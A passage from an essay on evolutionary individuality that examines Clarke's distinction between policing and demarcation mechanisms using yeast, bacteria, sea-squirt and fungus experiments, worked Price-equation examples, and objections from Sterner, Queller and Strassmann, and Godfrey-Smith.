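Ratcliff and colleagues worked out how this affects a mutation. In a cluster of 16 cells where half carry a mutation that arose at the first division, breaking any of the 15 links between cells releases a branch that is either all mutant or all normal. Eight of the 15 breaks release an all-mutant branch. By comparison, they found that if a clump shed random groups of up to eight cells, only 0.6% of the groups would be all mutant. That figure treats every possible set of cells as equally likely, which gives most weight to large sets. If groups of each size from one to eight were equally common, about 11% would be all mutant. The contrast is still large, but its size depends on how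 clumps break up.

A snowflake branch is also a less reliable bottleneck than an egg. If a mutation arose in a descendant of the cell at the branch's base, the branch can carry both mutant and normal cells, which a single-celled egg can't. Separating the two may then take several rounds of breakage.

The new clusters closely resembled their parents. Ratcliff and colleagues estimated that genetic differences accounted for 84% of the variation in cluster size at reproduction. Because clusters differed and passed their differences on, selection between them could be effective.

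#### The direct comparison

Pentz and colleagues tested whether the way groups form makes the difference. They engineered snowflake yeast and *floc* yeast from the same ancestor. In floc yeast, separate cells stick together in clumps. They kept 20 populations of each type for 24 weeks. Every day the yeast grew for 24 hours, which favored fast division, and then had to sink quickly to survive, which favored large groups. Afterwards, one strain from each population competed with its own ancestor.

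| | Snowflake yeast | Floc yeast |
|---|---|---|
| How cells form groups | Daughters stay attached | Separate cells stick together |
| Speed of sinking when grown alone | 1.3 times the original | 12 times the original |
| Advantage over ancestor in growth | 5.5% | 24% |
| Advantage over ancestor in sinking | 28% | 3% (not statistically significant) |

The evolved floc yeast sank twelve times as fast on its own but gained almost nothing when it had to sink alongside its ancestor, apparently because the ancestral cells stuck to the same clumps and sank with them. Pentz and colleagues measured how far cells of each type grouped with their own kind, on a scale where 0 is random grouping and 1 is complete separation. Five floc strains averaged 0.06, while snowflake yeast scores 1. So although large floc clumps did better, their success did little to favour the cells that made them large.

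This is good evidence that the way groups form affects where selection is effective, but it does not give a between-collective share of the kind Clarke proposed. Flocs merge and change as they sink, so the researchers couldn't measure the fitness of each group and apply Price's equation. Instead, they treated a growth advantage as a sign of selection on cells and a sinking advantage as a sign of selection on groups. But in a snowflake cluster where every cell has the same genes, faster division makes the whole cluster grow faster. The 5.5% growth advantage may therefore reflect selection between clusters too, although the trait belongs to the cells, as speed belongs to each deer in Williams's herd.

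The bottleneck also had a drawback. A useful new mutation in floc yeast can spread into many clumps, but in snowflake yeast it remains in a few clusters, all of which may be lost by chance. Pentz and colleagues found that chance influenced evolution much more in the snowflake populations. A bottleneck can increase the differences between groups and still make it less certain that selection will preserve the best groups.

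#### Tight and loose bottlenecks in bacteria

Biologists also use "bottleneck" for any sharp fall in population size, which can cause confusion. Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, passed populations of *Myxococcus* through ten life cycles, transferring either 1% or 15% of the bacteria from each cycle to the next. The bacteria had to cooperate to grow, form spores, germinate and kill other bacteria for food.

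The tighter bottleneck did not preserve all four traits. Bacteria from the 1% lines kept their ability to form spores and grew better than their ancestors, but they became worse at killing prey. Among the isolates tested for germination, no spores from the 1% lines germinated within four hours, while all those from the 15% lines did. Unlike the 1% lines, the 15% lines outcompeted their ancestors over the whole life cycle, even though they had lost much of their ability to form spores.

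Even the 1% transfer contained about 100,000 cells. With that many founders, only one part in 100,000 of the variance lies between populations, by the formula above. The lines also did not compete with one another. The experiment therefore shows that the size of a bottleneck can change which forms of cooperation survive inside a population, but it provides little evidence about the demarcation that a single founder makes possible.

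### Walls and skins

A single founder determines what a collective is made of at the start, but other cells may join it later. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes a case in another species of yeast. One strain forms snowflake clusters and sinks quickly. A second strain grows faster and lives as single cells, which can't form clusters but attach to the snowflakes and sink with them. The bottleneck doesn't stop these cells from attaching, however uniform the snowflake's own cells are.

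A physical boundary can both police and demarcate. Clarke classes skins and cell walls as demarcation mechanisms because they stop living things from moving between collections, which keeps the differences within each collection smaller than the differences across its boundary. She suggests that the cell wall may have produced one of the earliest transitions by turning a set of independent chromosomes or pieces of RNA into one individual. She also lists "engulfment", in which one living thing encloses another, among the policing mechanisms, which may reduce competition inside a unit.

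A small extension of the founder calculation shows why. Start with single-founder collectives, half of them all A and half all B, so that the variance between them is 0.25 and the variance within them is zero. In every round, replace a fraction m of each collective's members with cells from the general population. This brings each collective's proportion of A closer to the overall average by the same fraction, so the variance between collectives is multiplied by (1 − m)² in each round. After ten rounds without selection:

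| Members replaced in each round | Variance between collectives | Variance within collectives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.204 | 0.046 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0.220 |

If a tenth of the members change in each round, ten rounds are enough to make the collectives almost as mixed as if each had started with eight random founders. A wall that keeps that fraction near zero preserves the bottleneck's effect at both levels by excluding outside competitors from each collective and maintaining the differences between collectives.

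But a wall does not remove variation that is already inside it. If it surrounds five A cells and five B cells, the two types go on competing, and the wall cannot keep out a mutant that arises inside. Sterner imagines an inherited parasite in a clump of identical cells held together by a jelly-like material. The parasite lies within the clump's physical boundary but takes no part in the cells' cooperation. A biologist who counts the parasite as a member of the clump will find much more scope for selection inside it than one who does not, and the physical boundary does not determine which of them is right.

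### Hostility between insect colonies

An ant or honeybee colony has no skin, and its workers leave it every day. Hostility towards neighbouring colonies, which Clarke classes as demarcation, might serve a similar purpose to a skin, though she gives no measurements of its effect.

Hostility must have a different effect from a cell wall, because most workers have no offspring. If a tenth of a colony's honeybee workers moved to a neighbouring colony and laid no eggs, they would carry no genes into the next generation of either colony, but they would forage for the neighbour. A colony with unusually good foragers would then share its advantage with its neighbours, as the evolved floc yeast did with its ancestor. By keeping workers at home, hostility helps to make each colony's success depend on its own inherited traits. This supports selection between colonies by helping to meet Lewontin's second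 condition, that variation affects fitness.

Hostility to outsiders polices a colony to the extent that it keeps out unrelated workers that might otherwise lay eggs there or live on its food. But it doesn't limit conflict among workers that hatched in the colony, so honeybee workers also need to eat each other's eggs, however fiercely they guard the entrance.

### *Botryllus* and the rejection of neighbours

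Immune systems can also act on both sides of a boundary. Clarke treats the vertebrate immune system as a policing mechanism when it destroys mutant cells that arose within the body. Her example of an immune system that demarcates is that of *Botryllus schlosseri*, a sea squirt that grows in colonies on submerged rocks.

The colonies spread sideways and often meet. Sometimes two join their blood vessels and become a single colony. At other times they reject each other. An inflammatory reaction destroys the vessels that connect them, and scar tissue forms between them. Biologists think rejection protects a colony from cheats, whose cells can take over the production of eggs and sperm in a fused colony and contribute to more than half of its offspring.

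Each colony grows from one fertilised egg, so suppose that half the colonies are all A and half are all B. If every colony fused with a randomly chosen neighbour and the two contributed equally, each fused colony would have two founders. The variance between colonies would fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and the variance within them would rise from 0 to 0.125. Random fusion would therefore undo half of the bottleneck's effect at both levels, and rejection prevents this.

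Each *Botryllus* colony carries two versions of a highly variable recognition gene, and two colonies can fuse if they share at least one. If there were 100 equally common versions, two unrelated colonies would match only about 4% of the time. Two siblings whose parents carried four different versions would match three times in four, because they fail to match only when each parent gave them different versions. Most unrelated neighbours therefore reject each other, while close relatives often fuse. Fusion between relatives puts less genetic variation within a colony than fusion between strangers would.

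Clarke uses this to illustrate demarcation, since rejection keeps each colony separate, with its own evolutionary future. But she explains it in terms of policing, because a colony that rejects its neighbour keeps out cells that would compete with its own to produce offspring. By her definitions the reaction does both, whichever advantage caused it to evolve. Like a wall, it is less complete as policing than as a barrier, because recognising a foreign colony does not by itself remove a cheat that arises within the colony.

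Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, tested the effect inside the individual by comparing two variants of the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, one that could fuse with other individuals and one that could not. Cooperation remained high in the lines that could not fuse. It declined in every line that could, and the number of spores fell to about a third on average. The cause was mutants that invested less in the body of the fungus but competed better when they fused with normal individuals. Preventing fusion therefore protected cooperation within each fungus, but the experiment did not measure how much it strengthened selection between fungi.

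## Are policing and demarcation two functions or one?

A single-cell bottleneck removes variance from within collectives and adds the same amount between them. If every individuating mechanism did this, policing and demarcation would be two names for one function. Some of Clarke's own wording suggests that they all do. She writes that in an evolutionary transition, selectability must be "channeled, exported, up to a successor tier", as if there were a fixed supply of it. She also says that a mutation for stickiness shifts some of the capacity to differ in fitness from cells to clumps.

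One could turn this picture into an argument for a single function:

1. A population contains a fixed amount of heritable variation.
2. All of this variation lies either within collectives or between them.
3. Any variation that a mechanism removes from within collectives must therefore appear between them.
4. Selection acts on variation, so suppressing selection within collectives is the same as promoting selection between them.

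If the argument were sound, Clarke would have no reason to require both kinds of mechanism, because anything with one kind would automatically have the other.

### Sorting members that already exist

The argument works best for a mechanism that only changes which members live together. In the earlier example of two collectives of ten, every member has 2 + 5p − z offspring, where p is the proportion of altruists in its collective and z is 1 for an altruist and 0 for anyone else. Ten of the twenty members are altruists, so the variance of z in the whole population is 0.25, however the altruists are distributed between the two collectives.

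| Altruists in the two collectives | Variance between | Variance within | Selection between | Selection within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The two variances add up to 0.25 in every row, as the argument requires. The amounts of selection do not have a constant total. If we ignore the minus signs, they add up to 0.25, 0.52 and 1.00.

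This happens because the same variance has different consequences at the two levels. An altruist has one offspring fewer than a non-altruist in the same collective. But a collective of altruists averages four more offspring per member than a collective without any. In this example, therefore,

selection between collectives = 4 × variance between them,

selection within collectives = −1 × variance within them.

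Grouping altruists together both polices and demarcates, though it adds four times as much selection between collectives as it removes within them. The multipliers, 4 and −1, depend on how altruism affects fitness, not on who lives with whom. A mechanism can change one multiplier without changing anything else.

### Changing one kind of selection at a time

The next table starts from the original example and alters it in four ways.

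| Change to the example | Selection between | Selection within | Between-collective share | Altruists in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0.69 | 55.0% |
| Equal numbers of offspring inside each collective | 0.36 | 0 | 1 | 59.0% |
| Group benefit raised from 5 to 8 | 0.63 | −0.16 | 0.80 | 58.5% |
| All the altruists in one collective | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 75.0% |
| Five altruists in each collective, and equal numbers of offspring | 0 | 0 | undefined | 50.0% |

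Equalising offspring within each collective is policing alone. Suppose the members pool their food and share it so that each has the collective's average number of offspring, 5.2 in one and 2.8 in the other. Altruists then have as many offspring as their neighbours, so selection within collectives stops, while selection between collectives stays at 0.36. The first collective still contains eight altruists and two non-altruists, but this variation no longer affects which members have more offspring. Fair meiosis works this way on paired chromosomes.

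Raising the group benefit from 5 to 8 is demarcation alone. The collectives now average 7.6 and 3.4 offspring per member, so the difference between them matters more, while an altruist still has one offspring fewer than its neighbours. Average fitness also rises from 4 to 5.5, and a defender of the single function might object that a gap of one offspring changes the proportions less when everybody has more. Lowering the number of offspring that everyone has regardless of who else is in the collective from 2 to 0.5 removes this side effect. Average fitness returns to 4, while selection between collectives remains 0.63 and selection within them remains −0.16.

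The last row is the clearest counterexample to the argument. The two collectives have five altruists each, so selection between them has no differences to act on and is zero both before and after the members share their food. Selection within the collectives is −0.25 before sharing and zero afterwards. Policing has therefore removed all the selection without creating any at the higher level. The share is now undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

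#### What the share leaves out

The share rises to 1 whether a mechanism equalises offspring or gathers the altruists together, although only gathering them increases selection between collectives. Values below 1 are also ambiguous. Suppose the members of the original collectives share only part of their food, and this narrows the gap between altruists and their neighbours from one offspring to four-sevenths of one. Selection within collectives weakens to about −0.09 and the share is 0.80, the same as when the group benefit rises to 8. But altruists make up 56.7% of the next generation with partial food sharing, compared with 58.5% with the larger group benefit.

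A biologist who knew only that the share had risen from 0.69 to 0.80 could not tell whether competition had decreased within the collectives or increased between them. Reporting both amounts of selection alongside the share would show which had happened, and it takes no extra work because the share is calculated from them.

#### Policing that weakens selection at both levels

Policing can even reduce selection between collectives. In Frank's model of mutual policing, a group without policing has productivity 1 − Z, where Z is its members' average selfishness. Groups with averages of 0.2 and 0.8 produce 0.8 and 0.2. If both groups use policing to divide half their resources fairly, productivity becomes 1 − Z/2, before subtracting any productivity lost to policing itself. The groups then produce 0.9 and 0.6, so the gap between them halves from 0.6 to 0.3.

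In this model, policing protects a group from its selfish members, so a selfish group suffers less in competition with other groups. Policing also reduces the advantage that selfish members gain over their neighbours. It therefore weakens selection on selfishness both between groups and within them, so weakening one kind of selection does not always strengthen the other.

### When the total changes

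So far the amount of variation has stayed the same, but many of the mechanisms on Clarke's lists change it. Programmed cell death, for example, destroys variation. If a mutant cell dies this way before it divides, the mutation disappears from the body, and a later bottleneck has no variation to sort.

Sex does the reverse, increasing the variation between bodies without reducing the variation within them. Clarke says that it "adds heritable variation to the population". Suppose, for example, that both parents carry one copy of version A of a gene and one of version a. All their cells are alike, so there is no variation for this gene within either body or between them. On average, a quarter of their offspring will carry two copies of A, half will carry one, and a quarter will carry none. If we score each cell by its number of A copies, the variance between bodies has risen from 0 to 0.5, while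 the variance within bodies has stayed at 0.

The result is different if the members are gene copies instead of cells. Suppose each A counts as 1 and each a as 0. Each parent has one of each, so all the variance, 0.25, lies within bodies. Among the offspring, the total is still 0.25, but half lies within bodies and half between them. Someone who thinks policing and demarcation are one function could therefore say that sex only sorts genes.

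This is a fair point about genes, but the argument still fails. Policing in an animal includes suppressing competition among its cells, and the total has changed for cells. Even for genes, sorting does not explain how selection within bodies became weak, because fair meiosis had already stopped the two versions from competing over which enters an egg or sperm.

Sterner describes a stranger case, in which living together increases the total variance in fitness. In his hypothetical groups, every member's success depends on the quality of either the best or the worst member, determined at random. Suppose every group contains three members that would have one, two and three offspring if they lived alone. Without groups, the variance in their fitness would be 2/3. In groups, either all three have one offspring each or all three have three each. If these outcomes are equally common, the variance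 rises to 1, all of it between groups.

Sterner concludes that tying members' fitnesses together is not the same as both policing and demarcating, and the numbers support his conclusion. The members of a group no longer differ in fitness, so selection among them has stopped. But the groups all have the same make-up and differ in success only through luck. Their successors do not inherit that difference, so there is no selection between groups either. Variance in fitness is therefore not enough for demarcation, however much of it lies between groups.

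### Demarcation below and policing above

Clarke connects her two functions across levels. She writes that "demarcation mechanisms at level X-1 will counteract policing mechanisms at level X". If level X is the aphid clone, level X−1 is the single insect. The *Buchnera* strains that demarcate the insects therefore work against anything that suppresses selection inside the clone.

In the altruism example, suppose that altruism costs two offspring instead of one, so that differences between members matter more. Selection within the two original collectives doubles from −0.16 to −0.32. Selection between them falls from 0.36 to 0.27, because the collective with more altruists bears more of the extra cost. The share of selection that acts between collectives drops from 0.69 to 0.46. Altruists decline from 50% to 48.6% of the population, whereas they would have increased if altruism cost one offspring.

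Clarke's "will" is a little too strong. Demarcation at the lower level threatens a collective only if its members differ from one another. Sex makes tigers different from one another, but tigers mostly live alone, so they form no collective for sex to disrupt. If all the altruists live in one collective and all the non-altruists in the other, doubling the fitness that altruists give up still leaves selection within collectives at zero.

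Honeybees complicate the remark further. When a queen mates with many males, her workers vary more genetically, which by itself gives selection among them more to act on. But mating with many males also makes selection favour worker policing, so the extra variation has little effect on which workers reproduce. It therefore increases variation, which is one of Lewontin's conditions, while indirectly helping to remove another, that the variation affects fitness.

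Clarke's remark does not support the view that policing and demarcation are one function. Selection between the insects of a clone is the same thing as selection within that clone. Demarcating the insects increases this selection, and policing the clone reduces it. Demarcating the clone instead affects selection between that clone and others. The single-function argument works only if less selection among insects means more selection among clones, and the remark doesn't imply that.

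The remark does help explain the muscle cell, because the body's policing takes away the capacity that demarcation would have given the cell. Policing at one level is therefore a loss of demarcation at the level below, so a biologist has to specify the level before saying which function a mechanism serves.

### Effects, mechanisms and purposes

Policing and demarcation are different effects, but one mechanism can have both, just as feathers both keep a bird warm and help it to fly. Bottlenecks, cell walls and the rejection reaction in *Botryllus* all do some of each. Fair meiosis is close to pure policing, while *Buchnera* strains demarcate aphids without stopping an aphid's cells from competing.

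Clarke's definition makes better sense if it requires an individual's mechanisms to have both effects, policing and demarcation. A single mutation for stickiness can then satisfy it. Her wording could confuse readers because it requires an individual to have two "kinds" of mechanism. If the kinds were separate classes, a biologist would have to decide which one a bottleneck belonged to, and there would be no right answer.

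The word "function" is ambiguous too. It can mean what a thing contributes now to some larger capacity, which philosophers call its causal role. It can also mean the effect for which past selection favoured it. Clarke's definitions concern present effects on the capacity for selection, and the historical sense would give different answers for many of her examples:

- *Stickiness* arises by chance mutation in her story, so at first selection has not favoured it for anything. It has no historical function, though it already polices and demarcates.
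- *Egg-eating* by honeybee workers probably evolved because it favours their closer relatives, so any benefit to the colony as a unit may be incidental.
- *Rejection* in *Botryllus*, if biologists are right that it evolved to keep out cheats, has policing as its historical function. Its demarcating effect could be a by-product.

In some cases there may have been no conflict to suppress when a mechanism evolved. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* concludes that conflict was absent when multicellular life began, because the cells in a small clonal group have the same genetic interests. If so, clonal growth policed the first multicellular groups in Clarke's sense, although it did not evolve to suppress conflict. The review holds that conflict became important later in the transition.

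Counting functions by their history could give two, one or none for mechanisms that now both police and demarcate. It would also require evidence about ancient selection that biologists seldom have. Clarke needs the causal-role sense of function because she wants to predict how selection will act from now on. In that sense, though, the same structure can gain or lose a function when its surroundings change. A bottleneck, for example, loses one when there is no variation left for it to sort.

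### Cooperation and conflict

Cooperation and conflict are another well-known pair that looks much like Clarke's. In *Beyond society*, Queller and Strassmann (2009) propose near-unanimous cooperation as the defining trait of organisms. They plot living things by the amount of cooperation and conflict among their parts, and organisms are those with a lot of cooperation and very little conflict. Their slides *What is an organism?* describe the major transitions as having increased cooperation at higher levels and reduced conflict at lower ones. Reduced conflict might seem to correspond to policing, and increased cooperation to demarcation.

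Queller and Strassmann need separate axes for cooperation and conflict because strangers who ignore each other are neither cooperating nor in conflict. The pairs are alike in this one respect, since a collective can have no selection among its members and still take no part in selection as a whole.

But cooperation is different from demarcation, because both of Queller and Strassmann's axes describe how the parts of one thing interact. Clarke's muscle cell would do well on both axes and still lack demarcation.

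Low conflict is also not quite the same as policing. Honeybee workers that lay eggs and eat each other's eggs are in conflict, even though very few of their sons survive and there is little selection among them. Sterner stresses that Queller and Strassmann are interested in actual cooperation and conflict, not in what might happen. A group in which no cheat has yet arisen could have low conflict on their graph without having any mechanism to stop one, whereas Clarke would want to know whether it had such a mechanism.

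The two accounts differ most clearly on inheritance. *Beyond society* holds that organisms don't need genetic cotransmission, in which the parts' genes pass on together. It also treats development from a single cell, germ-soma separation and clonality as inessential, and Clarke agrees that no organism has to have these particular structures. But she can't treat inheritance itself as optional. As *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* observes, Queller and Strassmann's concept doesn't depend on how the interacting parts are inherited, so it can include an animal together with microbes it acquires from its surroundings. *Medicago* and its root bacteria might likewise rank high on cooperation, although seedlings rarely inherit their parent's bacteria.

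*Contextual organismality* also criticises the graph because giving a group a single position suggests that the group is fairly static, when ecological processes can strengthen or dissolve its unity. Clarke's measure has a similar problem if a biologist takes it only once.

Queller and Strassmann's graph is useful for comparing how well the parts of different living things work together, but it cannot show whether those things count as units of selection. To decide that, a biologist must also find out whether living things of the same kind differ in heritable ways that affect their success.

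## Objections to defining individuals by what their mechanisms do

Clarke classifies mechanisms by how they affect selection within and between collectives, regardless of what the mechanisms are made of. But a biologist can't tell how a mechanism affects selection within a collective until she knows what belongs to that collective. Sterner raises this objection in his critique of Clarke's account, and his main example is a clump of identical cells with an inherited parasite inside it.

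### Deciding who the members are

In Sterner's example, the cells and the parasites compete for limited resources. Suppose the clump has room for 100 inhabitants, and in one round of growth the parasites increase from 20 to 30 while the cells fall from 80 to 70. If the parasites are members of the collective, it contains two heritable types, one is replacing the other, and selection within the collective is 0.1 by Price's equation. If the parasites are not members, the 80 cells are all alike, selection within the collective is zero, and the clump has simply lost ten cells to parasites.

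The clump's degree of individuality therefore depends on whether the biologist counts the parasites as members, although the cells and parasites behave the same way in either case. Including the parasites usually lowers it, but not always. Sterner notes that a heritable parasite is also a trait of the whole clump. If some clumps carry it and others don't, selection between clumps may increase too, and individuality falls only if competition within the clump matters more than selection between clumps.

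This objection also applies to the distinction between policing and demarcation. Suppose the cells evolve a poison that kills the parasites. If the parasites are members, the poison suppresses selection among members, so it is a policing mechanism. If they are outsiders, there was no such selection to suppress, and the poison is a defence against them. So a biologist has to specify the members, as well as the level, before "policing" has a definite meaning. The two functions are then as distinct as before, but Clarke's definitions don't tell her how to specify the members.

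Sterner argues that Clarke can't simply include whatever helps to individuate the clump and leave out the rest, because she allows individuating mechanisms to involve things outside the individual. He also considers trying every possible grouping and choosing the one with the greatest individuality. But an animal with 20 species of gut bacteria, each of which could be included or left out, already gives 2²⁰ groupings, more than a million.

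Many of these groupings would qualify as individuals to some degree, because each needs only one policing mechanism and one demarcation mechanism, and such mechanisms are common. A cell that can't survive outside the body has little chance of founding its own lineage, so the chemistry that makes cells depend on one another helps to police them. Sterner expects any division of labour to have some policing effect. In principle, each mechanism could act on a different set of members, with no member common to all the sets.

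The number of candidates is less of a problem if the aim is to count. A biologist studying 30 mice counts 30 individuals whether she includes all, some or none of their gut bacteria, because the million candidates for each mouse overlap almost completely. But her choice affects the degree of individuality she assigns to each mouse, so the objection weakens Clarke's scale more than Clarke's claim that the concept helps biologists count.

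#### Gut bacteria and the permissive answer

Clarke discusses a real case in which two mechanisms imply different boundaries for the same individual. There is some evidence that the immune system accepts bacteria that a baby acquires from its mother at birth, and that it needs them to develop properly. The immune system may therefore help bind human and bacteria into one unit. The bottleneck, however, excludes these bacteria because they did not grow from the fertilised egg.

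She answers that something is part of an individual if even one mechanism gives it some capacity to be selected along with the rest. Bacteria that pass from mother to child can therefore be part of the child, even though the bottleneck excludes them.

The rule also seems to include Sterner's parasite. The parasite lives inside the clump and passes to the clump's offspring, so the two will often spread or die out together. Biologists already treat transposons as parts of the genome they exploit, so there is precedent for counting a parasite as part of the individual it harms, though this may sound odd. The rule gives a definite answer, but one consequence is that the infected clump is less of an individual.

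But the permissive rule leaves "the rest" undefined. It can add bacteria to a human body only if something has already picked out that body. It also provides no way to combine the mechanisms into one degree of individuality when some act on the human cells alone. Clarke also says that a human and her bacteria may be an individual "in respect of certain traits". The same child could then include her bacteria for digestion and exclude them for eye colour, so what she is made of would depend on which trait a biologist was studying.

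#### Mechanisms that line up other mechanisms

Sterner suggests reducing the problem by ranking mechanisms. Some affect selection more strongly than others, on more traits or under a wider range of conditions, and biologists could often ignore the lower-ranked ones. He would give special weight to any mechanism that makes other mechanisms act on the same members. In an animal, for instance, growth from a single cell helps ensure that the cells served by one germ line are largely the cells that the animal's immune system accepts.

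Clarke's two functions don't single out a mechanism that makes other mechanisms act on the same members, because it can do this without changing the amount of selection at either level. Suppose two mechanisms each police eight of a collective's ten members, each with respect to a different trait. If they come to police the same eight, they may suppress no more competition than before, but there is now one clear group of eight instead of two overlapping ones. Making the groups coincide is a third function, close to what "demarcation" means in ordinary English.

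Sterner develops this idea into his own account in *Individuality and the Control of Life Cycles*. He defines a *demarcator* as something that separates an individual's parts from everything else and is central to the control of the individual's life cycle, including its reproduction. Likely examples are a cell's membrane and an animal's immune system. Fair meiosis and single-cell bottlenecks probably do not qualify, so the term covers a different set of things from Clarke's "demarcation mechanism".

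A biologist can look for a demarcator without measuring fitness. In the infected clump, she would ask whether the jelly around the cells controls how the clump grows and reproduces, or whether something else does, such as signals that only the cells exchange. The parasite seems to be inside the individual if the jelly is in control, and outside if the signals are. This test leaves open how much selection happens on either side of the boundary, so it doesn't replace policing and demarcation, but it could supply the list of members that Clarke's definitions need.

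### Are two functions enough?

Sterner also argues that biologists need functions that policing and demarcation can't supply, even together. One is *fitness alignment*, which makes a member's success a better guide to its group-mates' success than to that of others in the population. Clarke herself proposed in 2014 that mechanisms that align fitness are what create groups.

In Sterner's example of groups that do as well as either their best or their worst member, alignment stopped selection within groups without creating heritable differences between them. A simpler case has neither policing nor heritable differences between groups. Suppose every group has three members, which normally have one, two and three offspring. Rain then falls on a random half of the groups. Each member of those groups has one more offspring than normal, and each member of the other groups has one fewer. The correlation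 between the fitnesses of two group-mates rises from −0.5 to 0.4, so the rain has aligned them. But the differences between group-mates haven't changed, so selection within groups is no weaker. And since groups don't inherit the rain, there is no selection between them either.

In 2016 Clarke wrote, though not in reply to Sterner, that interactions count as policing to the extent that they tie members' fitnesses together, and that this correlation must not be a temporary fluke. The second condition would exclude the rain, but not groups that stay for generations on patches of good or poor soil, where neighbours do well or badly together and still compete. To exclude those groups, Clarke has to require that the tie reduce heritable differences in fitness among members, which her definition of policing already does. Sterner is right that alignment is different from policing in this sense, but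 the better conclusion is that alignment is a poor test of whether a group is an individual.

#### The winner-takes-all contest

The other function is *fitness decoupling*, which weakens the link between a group's success and the average success of its members. Almost none of a person's cells have descendants in the long run, but this is little help in predicting how many children that person will have. Okasha has suggested that a group's fitness is the average of its members' fitnesses early in an evolutionary transition, and is separate from that average by the end. To choose the right mathematical model, biologists need to know how far this decoupling has gone.

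A germ line produces decoupling and also polices the cells. Sterner points out that a few winner-takes-all contests could have the same mathematical result. Most members would still leave no descendants, but they would compete fiercely, and nothing would determine in advance which of them reproduced.

In a hypothetical group of 100 cells, ten carry a mutation that helps them win contests. Only one cell founds the next generation, and its descendants replace the group. In one version, the founder is whichever cell occupies a certain position, regardless of its genes. In the other, the cells compete to be the founder, and a mutant always wins.

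| | Position decides | Contest decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cells that leave no descendants | 99 | 99 |
| Chance that the founder is a mutant | 10% | 100% |
| Expected selection within the group, by Price's equation | 0 | 0.9 |

The first row is the same in both versions, so a biologist who counted only the cells that leave descendants could not tell the versions apart. She would miss a mutation that spreads from a tenth of the cells to all of them in one generation. The example supports Sterner's claim that decoupling isn't a form of policing, but it also shows why biologists need the concept of policing. The contest even helps with demarcation, because a single winner is a bottleneck, though several winners per group would weaken this effect.

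Demarcation doesn't guarantee decoupling either. Sterner describes a case in which members form groups with others that are similar in one trait, and that trait is genetically linked to another that affects how long the group lasts. Groups then differ in heritable ways that affect their success, but a group's fitness may still be just the average of its members' fitness. So a biologist can't tell from Clarke's two functions which kind of group fitness to use in a model. This makes the definition less useful to modellers, but it gives no reason to doubt that policing and demarcation differ.

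#### Selection that goes nowhere

Sterner thinks the capacity for selection is too weak a basis for individuality, because selection does not always produce adaptation. In one hypothetical case, a group reproduces when every cell divides and sends one daughter cell to each new group. No cell can outbreed another, so policing is complete. But a useful mutation that arises in one cell of a ten-cell group can never spread through a whole group, because every descendant group will also have it in only one cell in ten.

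This case is less damaging than it looks, because Clarke requires demarcation too. Suppose that 5% of all cells carry the mutation. In groups that reproduce in this way, half the groups have one mutant each, and the variance between groups in the proportion of mutants is 0.0025. If each group instead grew from a single cell, one group in twenty would consist entirely of mutants, and the variance would be 0.0475, which is 19 times as much. What the first kind of group lacks is a strong demarcation mechanism. (Sterner mentions a many-celled bacterium, *Magnetoglobus multicellularis*, as a real organism worth comparing.)

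His broader point still holds. As cooperation becomes common, cheating often becomes more advantageous, and selection can settle into a stable mixture of cooperators and cheats. In Michod's models of the origin of multicellular life, a *modifier* such as a germ line can prevent this by changing how cooperating and cheating affect fitness, so that cooperation can become universal. Clarke's definitions cover what a germ line does to selection among cells, but they don't treat its effect on how another trait evolves as a separate function. A biologist can predict next year's gene frequencies without that distinction, but needs it to explain why a transition went to completion.

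### Godfrey-Smith's three properties

Peter Godfrey-Smith avoids some of these problems by naming particular properties. In his account, a well-developed collective has three properties that come in degrees: a bottleneck, a germ line and integration. Integration covers how far the parts divide up the work, how much they depend on one another and whether the collective maintains a boundary with its surroundings. He ranks sponges between loose clumps of cells and complex animals in integration.

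The great advantage of this list is that biologists can use it without measuring fitness. They can look for a one-celled stage, or check whether some cells never reproduce. Fitness is hard to measure even in a laboratory, and a capacity for selection is harder still. Sterner cites Austin Booth, who applied Godfrey-Smith's account to fungi that contain genetically different nuclei by drawing on what biologists already knew about how these fungi are built.

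The list also helps with comparisons between species. John Pepper and Matthew Herron ask whether a biologist studying ageing in coral should record the lifespan of one polyp (a single unit of the colony) or of the whole colony. Collectives with a bottleneck and a germ line have similar life cycles, so there is some reason to expect what holds for one to hold for another. But two collectives with a between-collective share of 0.8 may have nothing else in common.

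But a short list covers fewer cases. Marc Ereshefsky and Makmiller Pedroso object that it undervalues biofilms, which are layers of bacteria, often of several species, bound to a surface by a carbohydrate material. Biofilms have no genetic bottleneck and no single line of descent from parent to offspring, but Sterner reports that their members can become moderately alike by exchanging genes. Biofilms are a risky counterexample for a defender of Clarke to use, because Clarke has argued that biofilms of several species are not evolutionary individuals. Plants are a better counterexample for her, since they can be individuals with neither a bottleneck nor a germ line.

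Sterner adds that Godfrey-Smith explains why each of his three properties matters but not why there should be only three. They might be all that individuality requires, or just the ones biologists happen to have studied most. Clarke's account avoids this problem because any structure with the right effect qualifies.

The two approaches are closer than this contrast suggests. Godfrey-Smith includes a germ line because it stops body cells from evolving independently, which is Clarke's reason for calling it a policing mechanism. His list is therefore an alternative to her definition but is compatible with her distinction between policing and demarcation. In practice, biologists could use both, looking for the familiar structures first and turning to the functions when an organism lacks those structures.

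In *Individuality, the Major Transitions, and the Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, McConwell (2017) argues, more radically, that the accidents of evolutionary history have produced many types of evolutionary individual, which emerge, evolve and disappear. Clarke would describe the same variety as many ways of building one type. The disagreement matters in practice where different structures support different generalisations, as they may for ageing. It matters much less for predicting how a trait will spread, because Clarke then needs to know only how much selection acts at each level.

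### Individuals and units of selection

Clarke treats being an individual and being able to evolve by natural selection as almost the same thing. Critics have tried to show that something can have either property without the other.

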